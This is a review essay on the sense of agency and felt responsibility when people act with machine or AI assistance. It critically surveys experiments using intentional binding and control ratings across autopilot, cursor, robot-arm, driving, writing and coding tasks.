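# Sense of agency and felt responsibility when acting with AI assistance

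## Sense of agency, felt responsibility and accountability, and how each is measured

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. It is usually faint, and people who flick a switch or send a message notice it mainly when something interrupts it. Clinicians study its breakdown, especially in schizophrenia. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, quotes a patient whose fingers pick up a pen while the patient denies controlling them. Researchers in human-computer interaction have adopted the concept and its methods to study people who act with the help of a machine, such as an autopilot, a cursor aid, a robotic gripper or an AI model.

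Suppose a radiologist opens a chest scan that an AI program has marked as clear. She looks it over, agrees and signs the report. Four months later the patient returns with a tumour that is plainly visible on the old scan. This case involves four things that people don't usually distinguish when they talk about responsibility. The first is causation. Her signature closed the file and delayed the treatment, though how much she contributed depends on what she would have found without the AI. The second is her sense of agency, which is how much control she felt. She felt some control over the reading, but perhaps much less than over the click that signed it. The third is felt responsibility, which is how far she considers herself responsible for the miss. The fourth is accountability, which means that the hospital may require her to explain herself, whatever she feels.

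None of the four guarantees the others. People can feel control over things they do not cause, as with Moore's example of the placebo button. At most of the pedestrian crossings in a New York survey, timers ran the lights and the button did nothing, yet people keep pressing such buttons and believing they work. People can also cause things they do not control. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, imagine a man hiding in a tree to shoot an enemy. The thought of killing makes him tremble so badly that he falls, and his gun goes off and hits his enemy. His wish caused the shooting, but he had no control over it. They also describe a firing squad in which, by convention, one rifle holds a blank. Each soldier has a clear sense of agency over pulling the trigger but does not know whether his shot had any effect.

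Felt responsibility and accountability can just as easily occur without each other. The doctor who trained the radiologist ten years earlier might feel responsible on hearing of the missed tumour, even though he had no part in the reading or control over it and nobody will ever ask him to explain it. The head of department, who was on leave that week, might not feel responsible but still have to account for the miss to a review board.

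### Responsibility felt and responsibility owed

Psychologists have not settled on one meaning for felt responsibility. *Theorizing subjective responsibility at work* (Jønsson and Fasano, 2025) distinguishes "objective" responsibility, which is set out in job descriptions, formal goals and social norms, from the "subjective" responsibility a person experiences. It defines subjective responsibility as a felt obligation to act or take precautions so that something of value goes well in the future. Other psychologists reviewed in the paper treat responsibility as close to blame for a past failure. The radiologist could easily begin every shift feeling bound to catch tumours and still blame the software for this particular miss. Experiments on machine assistance mostly ask about an outcome that has already happened, so felt responsibility in that setting means a person's own report of how responsible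 they are for the outcome.

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a review board. The actor has to explain and justify what they did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and consequences may follow. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that most of this happens after the event, even where the forum was watching all along. Researchers can therefore find out whether someone is accountable by looking up who can demand an explanation from them, without using a questionnaire. A person's explanation does not prove that they feel responsible, because employees can follow an accountability system's guidelines and document everything they do with or without that feeling, as Jønsson and Fasano observe.

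### The feeling and the judgement of agency

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, divide the sense of agency into the feeling of agency, an automatic registration of whether one is the agent, and the judgement of agency, a belief about who caused the event. The feeling seems to need no concepts, and they note that even crickets can tell self-produced sensations from external ones. The judgement starts from the feeling and adds whatever else the person knows or believes about the situation. Moore gives the example of someone alone in a room whose action has an unexpected effect. The surprise weakens the feeling of agency, but the person concludes that they must have caused the effect because nobody else was there.

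Indirect measures and direct questions can also give different results when a machine carries out an instruction. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), participants pressed a key, then a scripted computer voice said "left" or "right" and a game character moved that way. An indirect measure gave no sign that participants felt agency over the character's movement, but when asked directly, they mostly judged that they had caused it if they had chosen the direction themselves.

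The best-known theory of the sense of agency, the comparator model, comes from research on how the brain controls movement. A person starts with a goal, such as moving a cursor onto a shadow on a lung scan, and the motor system turns that goal into a command to the hand. The system also uses a copy of the command, the efference copy, to predict where the hand will go and what the movement will look and feel like. The brain compares this prediction with the goal, which lets it correct errors sooner than if it waited for feedback. It also compares the prediction with the signals that come back from the eyes and joints, and the sense of agency depends on this second comparison. If the prediction matches the signals, the person feels that the movement and its effects were their own. If they differ, the feeling weakens or disappears.

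This account works well for a hand on a mouse but less well for a person taking advice, because the radiologist's motor commands provide no basis for predicting what the program will mark. Synofzik and colleagues raise a similar objection, citing an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner. Participants kept their arms still while another person stood behind them and reached forward, so that this person's arms appeared where the participants' own would be. Participants who heard each movement announced in advance reported a sense of control over these arms, which is an instance of vicarious agency. They had issued no motor command, so there was no efference copy to compare with what they saw.

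Wegner argued that people infer that they did something if they thought of it beforehand, what happened fits the thought, and they see no other cause. On this account, an AI program weakens the inference because it is an obvious alternative cause. Synofzik and colleagues reply that inference after the fact is too slow to fully explain agency, since the brain has to continuously distinguish self-made sensations from outside ones or the world would appear to lurch with every eye movement. As a compromise for shared control, *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* (Wen, Kuroki and Asama, 2019) suggests that a comparison may also take place at a higher level. The motion of an assisted car rarely matches the driver's sensory predictions exactly, and the driver's sense of agency may depend on whether the car does what the driver intended.

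Cue integration is the attempt to keep both the motor signals and the inference. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, take the mathematics from research on perception, where people who judge an object's size by sight and touch lean on whichever is less noisy. Each cue $i$ gives an estimate $\hat{S}_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the brain combines them as

$$\hat{S} = \sum_i w_i \hat{S}_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}.$$

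The weights add up to 1, and a noisier cue gets a smaller weight. Suppose, for illustration, that a motor prediction has a variance of 1 and visual feedback has a variance of 4. The prediction then gets a weight of 0.8 and the feedback gets 0.2. If the prediction's variance rises to 16, the weights swap, and the estimate depends mostly on what the person sees. The combined estimate is also more reliable than either cue alone, with a variance of 0.8 in the first case.

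Moore and Fletcher then add prior expectations by way of Bayes' rule. If $A$ stands for "I am the agent" and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two cues, then

$$p(A \mid c_1, c_2) \propto p(c_1 \mid A)\, p(c_2 \mid A)\, p(A).$$

The last term is what the person believed before the cues came in. A radiologist who has always thought of the program as a mere tool starts with a high value, and a colleague who thinks of it as a second doctor starts with a lower one. (Multiplying the cues in this way assumes that they are independent given $A$, which Moore and Fletcher concede will not always hold.) The theory can explain Wegner's borrowed arms, because the spoken previews get the weight when the motor cue is missing. Some caution is needed, though, because some set of weights will fit nearly any result unless a researcher has measured each cue's reliability beforehand. Moore and Fletcher call the evidence indirect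 and say a better test would vary the reliability of two agency cues independently, as researchers on sight and touch have done.

### Clocks and intervals

The feeling of agency is hard to measure because people asked about it report a judgement, which may differ from the feeling. Researchers therefore measure it indirectly, most often through intentional binding, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. *Temporal binding past the Libet clock* illustrates this with an old, slow smartphone. When a tap opens an app, people judge the tap to have come a little later, and the app to have appeared a little earlier, than if either had happened alone. Psychologists dispute whether the effect reflects agency at all or only causation, prediction or attention, so many now prefer the neutral name "temporal binding".

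The older way to measure it uses a clock face with one fast hand, which goes round in 2,560 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). Wen and colleagues describe four blocks of trials:

1. The participant presses a key whenever she likes and nothing follows. She reports where the hand was when she pressed.
2. A tone sounds at a random moment, with no key press. She reports where the hand was when she heard it.
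3. She presses the key and the tone follows 250 ms later. She reports the position for the key press.
4. She presses the key and the tone follows as before, but now she reports the position for the tone.

*Decoding time from space* (Han, Steinborn and Cao, 2026) explains that positions on the clock face convert directly into time. On a face with 60 marks, each mark represents about 43 ms, so a participant who pressed at mark 30 and reports mark 31 has placed her action about 43 ms too late. The experimenter averages these errors within each block, then subtracts the average for blocks without a consequence from the average for blocks with one. A key press reported later when a tone follows it shows action binding, and a tone reported earlier when a key press precedes it shows outcome binding. The subtraction matters because people misplace moving objects for reasons unrelated to agency. For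 example, they tend to remember a moving hand as further along than it was.

The clock method shows which of the two events has shifted, but it needs many trials, and participants must watch the clock, so they can't search a scan for tumours at the same time. Didion and colleagues give this visual demand as a reason to prefer interval estimation in tasks with a lot to look at. In interval estimation, the participant acts, an effect follows after a short delay, and the participant estimates the delay. Experimenters usually don't tell participants the true range of delays. In *Interplay of Agency and Ownership*, for instance, a tone came 100, 400 or 700 ms after a button press, but participants believed it could come at any point up to 1,000 ms. Participants may practise first. In one experiment, Didion and colleagues ran 40 practice rounds and showed the true delay after each estimate.

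People often misjudge short intervals, so a low estimate alone is little evidence of binding. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, insist that binding must be measured as the difference between estimates after a voluntary action and estimates in a suitable baseline. The baseline can be a passive movement, in which the experimenter pushes the participant's finger down on the key, or an outside event that the participant only watches.

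In a hypothetical experiment, participants press a key to confirm a target on a screen, and a tone follows exactly 500 ms later. They find the target themselves in half of the trials, and a program finds it for them in the other half. Each condition has its own passive baseline.

| Invented data, true delay 500 ms | Estimate, passive press | Estimate, own press | Binding (passive minus own) |
|---|---|---|---|
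| Without assistance | 450 ms | 380 ms | 70 ms |
| With assistance | 455 ms | 430 ms | 25 ms |

Without assistance the participants' own action shortened the interval by 70 ms, and with assistance by only 25 ms. A researcher who accepts binding as a sign of agency would read the 45 ms gap as a weaker feeling of agency under assistance. Had binding grown from 25 to 70 ms, the same researcher would report a stronger one. (The estimates are of a realistic size. For true delays of 500 ms, *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency* gives averages between 362 and 381 ms in active trials and between 442 and 462 ms in passive ones.)

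If the passive estimate with assistance were 500 ms instead of 455 ms, binding would be 70 ms in both rows, so assistance would have had no effect on it. Estimates after participants' own presses would still rise from 380 to 430 ms, because something about the assisted trials, perhaps the livelier display, had made intervals seem longer in general. This is why Kong and colleagues want researchers to test the difference between the two binding scores directly. Finding significant binding in one condition and none in the other is not enough to show that assistance changed binding.

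By that standard, the Dublin experiment on instructing a computer is less secure than it first appears, because Didion and colleagues had no passive condition and tested estimation errors against zero. The errors differed between the voice command and the character's movement, but they may partly reflect differences in how people time a voice and a moving picture. Kong and colleagues also caution that an "implicit measure" of agency is one taken without asking people about agency, which does not imply that it measures an implicit kind of agency.

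Both procedures work best over fractions of a second. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) count this as an advantage for studying clicks and taps. They also like that binding varies by degree, unlike the answer to a yes-or-no question, but they doubt that it suits activities on much longer timescales. For example, if a doctor weighs an AI's advice for a minute, a researcher could time her final key press and the tone after it, but the key press is only a small part of the decision.

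### Ratings of control and of responsibility

Experimenters measure the judgement of agency by asking participants about it. They may ask a yes-or-no question ("Do you feel that you controlled the object on the screen?"), have participants sort trials into those they controlled and those something else controlled, or offer a rating scale, often from 1 to 7. Wen and colleagues warn that the format affects the answers, and that people who notice several conditions tend to spread their ratings across them even when their sense of agency has not changed. Studies of assistance are vulnerable to this bias because participants can usually tell whether the help is on and may guess that their ratings should differ.

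The wording of a question also affects what it measures. Didion and colleagues asked people, after every 18 trials, how much they had caused the character to move, on a scale from 0 to 4. Causing something is slightly different from controlling it. The radiologist might agree that she caused the report to go out but deny that she controlled what it said. Some questionnaires measure a person's general beliefs about being in charge of their actions, rather than their experience of a particular event. *Empowered or Constrained?* uses one of these, the Sense of Agency Scale, which has items such as "I am fully in control of what I do". It would be poorly suited to measuring how an AI program affected someone's sense of agency over one diagnosis.

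Ratings of responsibility look similar to ratings of control, and researchers sometimes combine them. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* describes a test of a gripper that helps its user catch a slipping object. Participants rated four statements from 1 to 7, including "I was in control of the gripper" and "I was responsible for stopping the object", and the researchers added the ratings into one agency score. This score is reasonable for measuring an overall impression of the device, but it cannot identify users who feel little control and full responsibility, because their low and high ratings cancel out.

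Separate scales let participants assign high responsibility to both the human and the AI, whereas if they divide 100 points between the two, every point given to the AI is taken from the human. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* used separate scales. Participants read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement and rated control, ownership of the decision, the human's responsibility and the AI's responsibility, each from 1 to 7. The weakness of this method is that participants read about a decision instead of making one, and the text itself states how much authority the human had.

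Even after a real decision, a person's rating of felt responsibility can depend on who they expect to read it. A radiologist may circle a 6 on an anonymous form and a 3 on one that she expects the review board to see. To measure felt responsibility without this self-protection, researchers have to separate anonymous ratings from those that participants expect an evaluator to see.

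## The case that more automation means a weaker sense of agency

The simplest prediction is that the more of the work a machine does, the less people feel like the author of the result. When a radiologist reads a scan alone, she has plenty of signs that the reading is hers: she chose where to look, decided that a shadow mattered, marked it, and saw the report come out as she expected. If a program finds the shadow for her, she loses one of these signs and gains another explanation for how she noticed it. If the program also grades the shadow, she loses a second sign, and if it drafts the report, little except her signature marks the reading as hers.

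Cue integration makes this more precise. In the Bayesian version, each independent cue multiplies the odds that one is the agent:

$$\frac{p(A \mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}{p(\bar{A} \mid c_1,\dots,c_n)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(\bar{A})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(c_i \mid A)}{p(c_i \mid \bar{A})},$$

where $\bar{A}$ stands for "I am not the agent". Suppose, for illustration, that the radiologist starts with even odds and has four cues, each three times as likely if she is the agent as if she isn't. Together they put the odds at 81 to 1, a probability of 0.99. Removing the cues one at a time lowers it to 0.96, 0.90, 0.75 and finally 0.50. So the view doesn't require every step of automation to cost the same amount. A little help might cost almost nothing, and the same amount of extra help later on might cost a lot. (This assumes that the strength of the feeling follows the probability directly, which is a guess.)

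### Four autopilot settings

The best-known evidence comes from an aircraft simulator. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested 13 people from the French aerospace lab who had no particular expertise in flying. On each trial, the participant watched an aircraft follow its planned route until another aircraft, marked by a red circle, appeared in the way. Avoiding it required entering a new heading into the autopilot with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to activate it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the press. A message appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms after the press, showing whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. The participant then estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds, believing that it could be anything up to 2,999 ms.

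The four settings differed in who did which step:

| Setting | Detects the conflict | Chooses the heading | Enters it on the wheel | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Autopilot | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Autopilot | Autopilot | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and entry | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot | Participant |
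| Full automatic control | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

Each participant completed nine trials in each setting, three at each delay, with the settings in random order. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the avoidance manoeuvre.

With each step that the autopilot took over, participants' estimates of the delay grew longer and their causal ratings fell. Berberian and colleagues interpreted the longer estimates as weaker binding, and so as a gradual loss of agency. Leaving aside the effects of the actual delay and stable differences between people, automation accounted for about 69% of the remaining variation in the estimates and 79% of that in the ratings. The correlation between the two measures across the four settings, calculated within each person, averaged −0.84, so participants usually judged the delay to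 be longer in the settings where they felt less like the cause.

Participants' estimates differed among the three settings in which they pressed the button, even though the press, the green light, the message and the interval they timed were the same in all three. Only what came before the press differed. A theory based only on whether the actual outcome matches the predicted one has trouble explaining this. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency in their own right, which is consistent with cue integration.

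The experiment's design weakens this result, because the fully automatic setting had no key press and participants timed the interval from the green light and sound instead. Moving to full automation therefore changed what people were timing as well as who was acting. This problem doesn't affect the other three settings, which still differed from one another.

Nine trials per setting is also very few for a measure that Wen and colleagues call very noisy. But noise usually makes an effect harder to detect, and this effect was large and consistent, so the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance. The exact effect sizes are less trustworthy, because small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate it.

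The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because each person's figure comes from only four pairs of numbers. Any two measures that consistently rise or fall with automation will correlate strongly, even if they change in different patterns. For example, if someone's causal ratings fell evenly from 3 to 2, 1 and 0 while their estimates rose from 1.2 to 1.3, 1.4 and then 1.9 seconds, the correlation would still be −0.91. A high correlation here confirms that automation affects both measures, but it is weak evidence that they track a single experience.

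At the shortest delay, 750 ms, automation had no significant effect on the estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding operates in a window of time that varies with the task, and that people expect an aircraft to respond slowly. Alternatively, automation may have lengthened every estimate by the same proportion. A 10% increase, for example, would add 225 ms at the longest delay but only 75 ms at the shortest, which an experiment with three trials per person could easily miss. Under either explanation, the autopilot result depends on delays of 1.5 seconds or more, far longer than the 250 ms in the original clock procedure.

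### Replications with a key and a tone

*Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction* (Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes, 2021) reports a much larger test of a much simpler kind of automation, run by the University of Bristol and the technology company Thales. The 180 participants, recruited online, listened for a tone that followed a key press by 1,250 to 2,250 ms. Some pressed the key whenever they liked, some pressed it after a warning from the computer, and for the rest the computer triggered the tone itself. They all then reproduced the interval by pressing the spacebar twice. On average, participants who chose when to press made it 29 ms too short, those who had a warning made it 31 ms too long, and those for whom the computer triggered the tone made it 84 ms too long.

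Each participant experienced only one level of automation, so nobody could adjust their answers to fit a pattern across conditions. The warning condition matters most for the argument because its participants made the same movement as those who acted freely and had lost only some of the initiative. But individual errors varied widely, with standard deviations of roughly 370 to 410 ms, so we can infer little about any one person from the averages.

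Participants also had to remember either two letters or eight while they did this. In the warning condition, the heavier load raised the average error from 2 to 61 ms, and it made no reliable difference in the other conditions. This bears on an objection to the autopilot study, which had no passive baseline for each setting: people with less to do might simply experience time differently. In Bristol, having more to do lengthened the estimates, if it did anything. On that evidence, the lighter work of supervising an autopilot should have shortened them, which is the opposite of what happened. (Holding letters in memory is admittedly a different kind of work from steering an aircraft.)

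A companion experiment used shorter delays, from 500 to 1,500 ms. Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021), in *Human-machine sense of agency*, again found the strongest binding with the least automation and the lightest load. This partly addresses the concern about long delays, though the effect of delay again differed between automation conditions.

### Does agency fall by degrees?

These experiments fit a steady decline, but a computer-mouse experiment published in the same year as the autopilot study did not. In *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, Coyle, Moore and colleagues asked 24 people to move a cursor from the centre of the screen to whichever of two targets they preferred. A beep followed each hit after 150, 400 or 700 ms, and participants estimated the delay. An algorithm pulled the cursor towards the targets with a strength of 0, 3, 6 or 9.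 At the highest strength, the cursor carried on to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

Only the step from mild to medium help made a significant difference to binding, although the researchers had expected each increase in help to weaken it a little more. Participants underestimated the delay by 16.8 ms without help and by 16.3 ms with mild help, then overestimated it by 9.9 ms with medium help and by 4.5 ms with strong help. *Replicating and Applying a Neuro-Cognitive Experimental Technique in HCI Research* (Coyle, 2013) describes the change between mild and medium help as a possible tipping point, up to which a computer can help without reducing the user's sense of agency.

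Participants' comments suggest they noticed the mild help, so knowing about assistance isn't enough to weaken binding. The flat stretch at low levels of help also fits the arithmetic above, where losing the first cue hardly mattered. The flat stretch at high levels is harder to reconcile with it, because strong help took over most of the movement and should have weakened binding the most.

The evidence for a tipping point is weak, though. The overall test was right at the conventional limit, with p = 0.05, and the standard deviations ranged from 71 to 86 ms, several times the 26 ms drop. With four noisy averages, a gentle slope can easily look like a step. In another experiment in the same paper, tapping one's own forearm instead of a key raised binding by 67 ms, so the input device may matter more than the amount of help. This comparison is rough because that experiment used the clock method.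 Coyle asked for further replication, and the obvious test is to try intermediate levels of help, as he and his colleagues proposed.

Two later studies covered the range of automation in finer steps, but they measured agency with ratings. *SoftNash* (2025) compared eight modes of force guidance, in which a device steers the user's hand along a path. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average agency rating was 2.05 under the most rigid guidance and 6.37 with no guidance. Most of the change came in the middle. One step toward softer guidance raised the average from 3.68 to 5.39, and the three softer modes after that added less than a point.

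Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, studied 24 people steering a robot arm by joystick towards a can. The arm's direction was a blend of two commands,

$$a_{\text{output}} = \alpha\, a_{\text{robot}} + (1-\alpha)\, a_{\text{user}},$$

where $\alpha$ was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the joystick still decided whether the arm moved and how fast, but not where it went. Ratings of control fell as $\alpha$ rose, and again they seemed to change more in the middle of the range than at either end. The arm took shorter paths when the robot had more say, so people felt least in control when they were performing best.

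These ratings are especially open to the bias that Wen and colleagues describe because, after each pair of trials, participants had to judge which trial had given them more assistance before rating their control over the second one. Collier and colleagues took no indirect measure to compare with the ratings.

Cue integration can explain flat stretches at both ends of the curve. If the user starts out doubting that they are the agent, the formula above gives a curve that is shallow at the ends and steep in the middle. But it can also give a nearly flat start or an even slope, depending on the starting odds and the strength of the cues. The curves therefore fit the theory but are a weak test of it until someone measures the starting odds and cue strength separately.

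The newest experiments in this line use swarms of small robots that together form an interface and can move by themselves. *Effect of Robotic Modular Interface Assistance Type on Sense of Agency* (Jobert, Leone et al., 2025) compared nine levels of assistance and found that users' sense of agency fell as the robots' autonomy rose. How the robots coordinated with one another also seemed to matter, which a single scale from manual to automatic does not capture. *Swarm UIs* (Jobert, Korghlou et al., 2026) reported three further experiments, in which more assistance again meant a weaker sense of agency, whether the task was easy or hard. The predictability of the robots' movements affected sense of agency only with the least assistive techniques. This fits the comparator model, because a user who does little of the moving makes few predictions that a robot could violate.

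The shape of the curve would matter most in driving. The standard scale for cars runs from Level 0, with no automation, to Level 5, where the car drives itself everywhere a person could. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to do everything else, including watching the road. At Level 3 the driver only has to respond when the car asks. Wen and colleagues worry that people who no longer feel agency over a Level 2 car will treat it as a Level 3 car, and they ask where that threshold lies. They describe a test in which reminders from the car kept drivers' hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, yet people still failed to stop it from hitting an obstacle. The test shows a failure of engagement but doesn't establish what those drivers felt.

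Direct evidence on drivers' agency is sparser. Zanatto and colleagues cite two studies in which driving support weakened drivers' sense of agency. The level of automation is evidently not the only factor, however. In a simulation of autonomous driving by Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Sense of Agency in Human*, an indirect measure of agency was highest when the system explained both its immediate and its longer-range intentions. Some experiments find the reverse of the usual trend. In *The Role of Variability in Human-Machine Interaction Experience* (2026), for example, agency ratings rose with assistance that improved performance.

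### Help with deciding

A cursor aid or a robot arm changes how a person carries out an action, while a chatbot more often affects what the person decides to do. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that research has neglected agency over decisions. Kong distinguishes "decision-level agency", the experience of originating a decision and committing to it even when no movement follows, from control over bodily movements and control over outcomes. On this view, deciding is itself something people do, since they select, revise, hold back or commit to intentions. If so, a generative AI system could weaken agency before the user moves at all. Kong proposes ways to test this but reports no data.

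The autopilot study comes close to testing this. The only change between its first two settings was that the autopilot took over the choice of heading, and both measures declined. Participants timed the autopilot's response and rated how far they had caused the manoeuvre, so both measures concern control over an outcome. The declines suggest that losing the decision weakens the sense of agency over the outcome, but the study did not measure the participants' experience of deciding. Advice can separate the two parts of Kong's definition. A radiologist who accepts the program's reading did not originate the judgement, but she may feel fully committed to it.

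Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, reanalysed brain recordings from 27 people playing a game in which they turned over cards for points and risked hitting a losing card. In one condition, participants were led to believe that an AI system was reading their brain activity and playing inaudible sounds to sharpen their visual processing, though no such system existed. About half fully believed this, and most of the others had only minor suspicions. Villa and colleagues conclude that merely believing in AI assistance reduces the sense of agency, though the experiment may be less direct evidence about cognitive help than it first appears.

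The data don't support that conclusion. Villa and colleagues didn't ask participants how much control they felt, so the claim is based entirely on the power of two bands of brain waves, alpha and low beta. Even the direction of the change is unclear, because power was lower without the supposed AI in the statistical results, but the discussion describes it as lower with the AI. An earlier study that they rely on linked higher power in these bands to a stronger sense of agency, so their statistics would mean that participants felt more agency when they believed they had the AI. The paper acknowledges that attention, mental load and fatigue also affect these brain waves. Turning over a winning card instead of a losing one changed alpha power about ten times as much as the supposed AI did.

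### Text and code written with language models

Language models can take over both the deciding and the doing, so the view predicts that people who write or program with them will lose much of their sense of agency. But most of the evidence is about ownership, not agency. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) distinguishes psychological ownership, the experience that a thing is "mine", from authorship, which is a claim people make, and from the sense of agency. Feeling in control can produce a feeling of ownership, but so can knowing a thing intimately or putting a lot of oneself into it. People sometimes claim authorship of AI-generated text that they don't feel is theirs.

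Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, ran a controlled experiment on computer science students and analyzed data from 55 of them. The students solved three introductory C problems with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher, 89% against 69%, but considered only 45% of the answers they submitted their own, compared with 81% in the web search group. The ChatGPT group also remembered less about the tasks two days later.

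Both groups had outside help, so the gap between them reflects the kind of help rather than help in general. Each student used only one of the tools, so they couldn't have set their ratings by comparing the two. But the question doesn't separate how much of the program students produced from how much control they felt. A student who pasted in half of the program and answers "45%" may be accurately reporting who wrote what, and could still have felt in complete control while deciding what to ask for and what to keep.

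Studies of writing mostly find that people feel less ownership of a text as the AI contributes more. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) reviews findings that ownership falls as people write less of the text themselves, and that help with generating ideas lowers it too. According to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), paragraph-length suggestions lower ownership more than single-sentence ones, and an AI that acts as the writer lowers it more than one that acts as an editor. In that paper's own experiment, people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories.

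People in these studies may not all be rating the same thing. In *From Use to Oversight* (2026), some users of AI writing assistants said that a text was theirs if it reflected their own thoughts and arguments, while others said that they had to have done the writing. If a model turned a detailed outline into prose, the first group would lose little sense of ownership and the second would lose a great deal, but an average rating would combine the two. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) raises the possibility that matching the writer's style might reduce the loss, but in earlier work described by *Vibe Interventions*, personalization alone did not increase ownership, whereas having more influence over the text did.

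Automating a step may also leave the sense of agency unchanged in some cases. *GazeCopilot* (2025) compared three ways of prompting an AI coding assistant, including prompts that the system generated automatically using the programmer's eye movements. Writing the prompt is one of the few steps that a programmer with an AI assistant still performs, so automating it should reduce agency. However, ratings of control and ownership did not differ significantly. This result doesn't rule out a small loss.

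These studies of writing and coding all rely on self-report, so they measure people's judgement of the finished product rather than their feeling of agency while working on it. Intentional binding would help little here, because an hour of prompting and editing has no single action and effect to time.

The most detailed record of what people and agents did comes from a university course in which 18 pairs of students had a week to build an application with AI coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Is This Code Mine?*, surveyed 33 of the students and compared their answers with the history of their projects. The students credited themselves with about half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code, and most could neither explain the code to a colleague nor change it without the agent. This is what the view predicts, but how much ownership a student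 felt was related to how much of the generated code they had read, and had no clear relation to how much the agent had done according to the project's history.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose a fixed amount of authorship with each step they hand to a machine, since reading the code doesn't return any step to them. But the finding needs confirmation. Pinto and colleagues had no group working without agents, and they describe these analyses as exploratory because the sample was small and they ran many tests. Agents also made at least three quarters of the recorded changes across the class, which may have left too little variation to detect a relationship. The influence could also run the other way, since students who already felt that the code was theirs may have been more willing to read it.

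## The case that successful assistance strengthens the sense of agency

Counting the steps a machine takes over ignores how well the task goes. People who reach a goal tend to think they controlled what happened along the way, so a machine that helps them reach it could strengthen their sense that they produced the result, especially if they don't notice the help. Suppose the radiologist's software silently discards any click that would mark healthy tissue as a tumour. Her reports are accurate, and if she doesn't know what the software does, she will probably conclude that she read the scans well.

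Her reasoning is partly sound, because success can be another cue that she was the agent. If she expects to succeed 90% of the time when the reading is hers and 30% of the time when it isn't, success triples the odds that it was hers. Hidden help raises the 30% figure without her knowledge. If the software makes success 90% likely whatever she does, her success is not evidence of control.

### Steering a dot with hidden help

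In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) tested this idea on 17 students with a computer game. A dot moved across the screen at a constant speed, and the student had to steer it into a square near one corner as quickly as possible. Each tap of the left or right arrow key turned the dot by 10 degrees. The delay between tap and turn was 100, 400 or 700 ms and stayed the same throughout a trial.

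In half of the trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, if the dot was already heading within 90 degrees of the square, the computer ignored commands that would have turned it away. When the dot arrived, the student rated their control over it from 1 to 9. Each student did ten trials with each combination of delay and help, in random order.

The researchers told the students that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control, but didn't mention the help. Only one student noticed that many commands failed while the dot was heading for the square. The computer had discarded 31.5% of commands at the shortest delay, 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest.

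With delays of 400 and 700 ms, the students rated their control higher with help than without it, but at 100 ms help made no difference to the ratings. Likewise, help shortened the trials and reduced the number of key presses only at the two longer delays.

This is hard to explain with the comparator model if each key press is matched to its effect. Help should then have lowered the ratings, most of all at 700 ms, where half of the commands failed. If people instead infer agency from reaching the goal, ratings should rise wherever help improves the result, as they did. Wen and colleagues explain the role of delay by cue integration. When the dot responds late, people can't easily tell which turn belongs to which key press, so they rely less on the match and more on how well they did.

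Matching still affected students' sense of control. With help, students at the 400 ms delay performed at least as well as unassisted students at 100 ms, but they rated their control lower.

However, the 100 ms result doesn't fit this explanation well. If students relied on the match at that delay, losing almost a third of their commands should have lowered their ratings, but it didn't. They pressed fewer keys at 100 ms, so perhaps there were too few failures to notice.

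The higher ratings could also arise if people compare the dot's path with the path they wanted, as Wen, Kuroki and Asama later suggested for drivers of assisted cars. At a delay of 700 ms, a student can easily press the key again before the first turn appears, and so turn too far. When the computer discards the extra press, the dot moves more as the student intended, which improves the match. The experiment is therefore evidence against matching at the level of single key presses, but not against every kind of comparison.

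In the researchers' statistical model, help affected the ratings only through performance. The model's perfect fit to the data doesn't confirm this, because the model allowed help and delay to affect both performance and ratings, and performance to affect ratings, so it would have fitted almost any data from this design. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't establish a causal link between performance and the sense of agency, because they measured both without directly controlling either.

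### Success that people know they didn't earn

An earlier game tested whether people take credit for success that comes from outside. Metcalfe and Greene (2006), in *Metacognition of Agency*, had participants move a cursor to touch Xs falling down a screen and avoid Os. In the "magic" condition, the computer counted near misses as hits. Performance affected judgements of control, but Metcalfe and Greene concluded that people knew when they were in control and when they weren't. Later papers often cite only the first result, as evidence that ratings of control follow performance even when people know that the performance has an outside cause.

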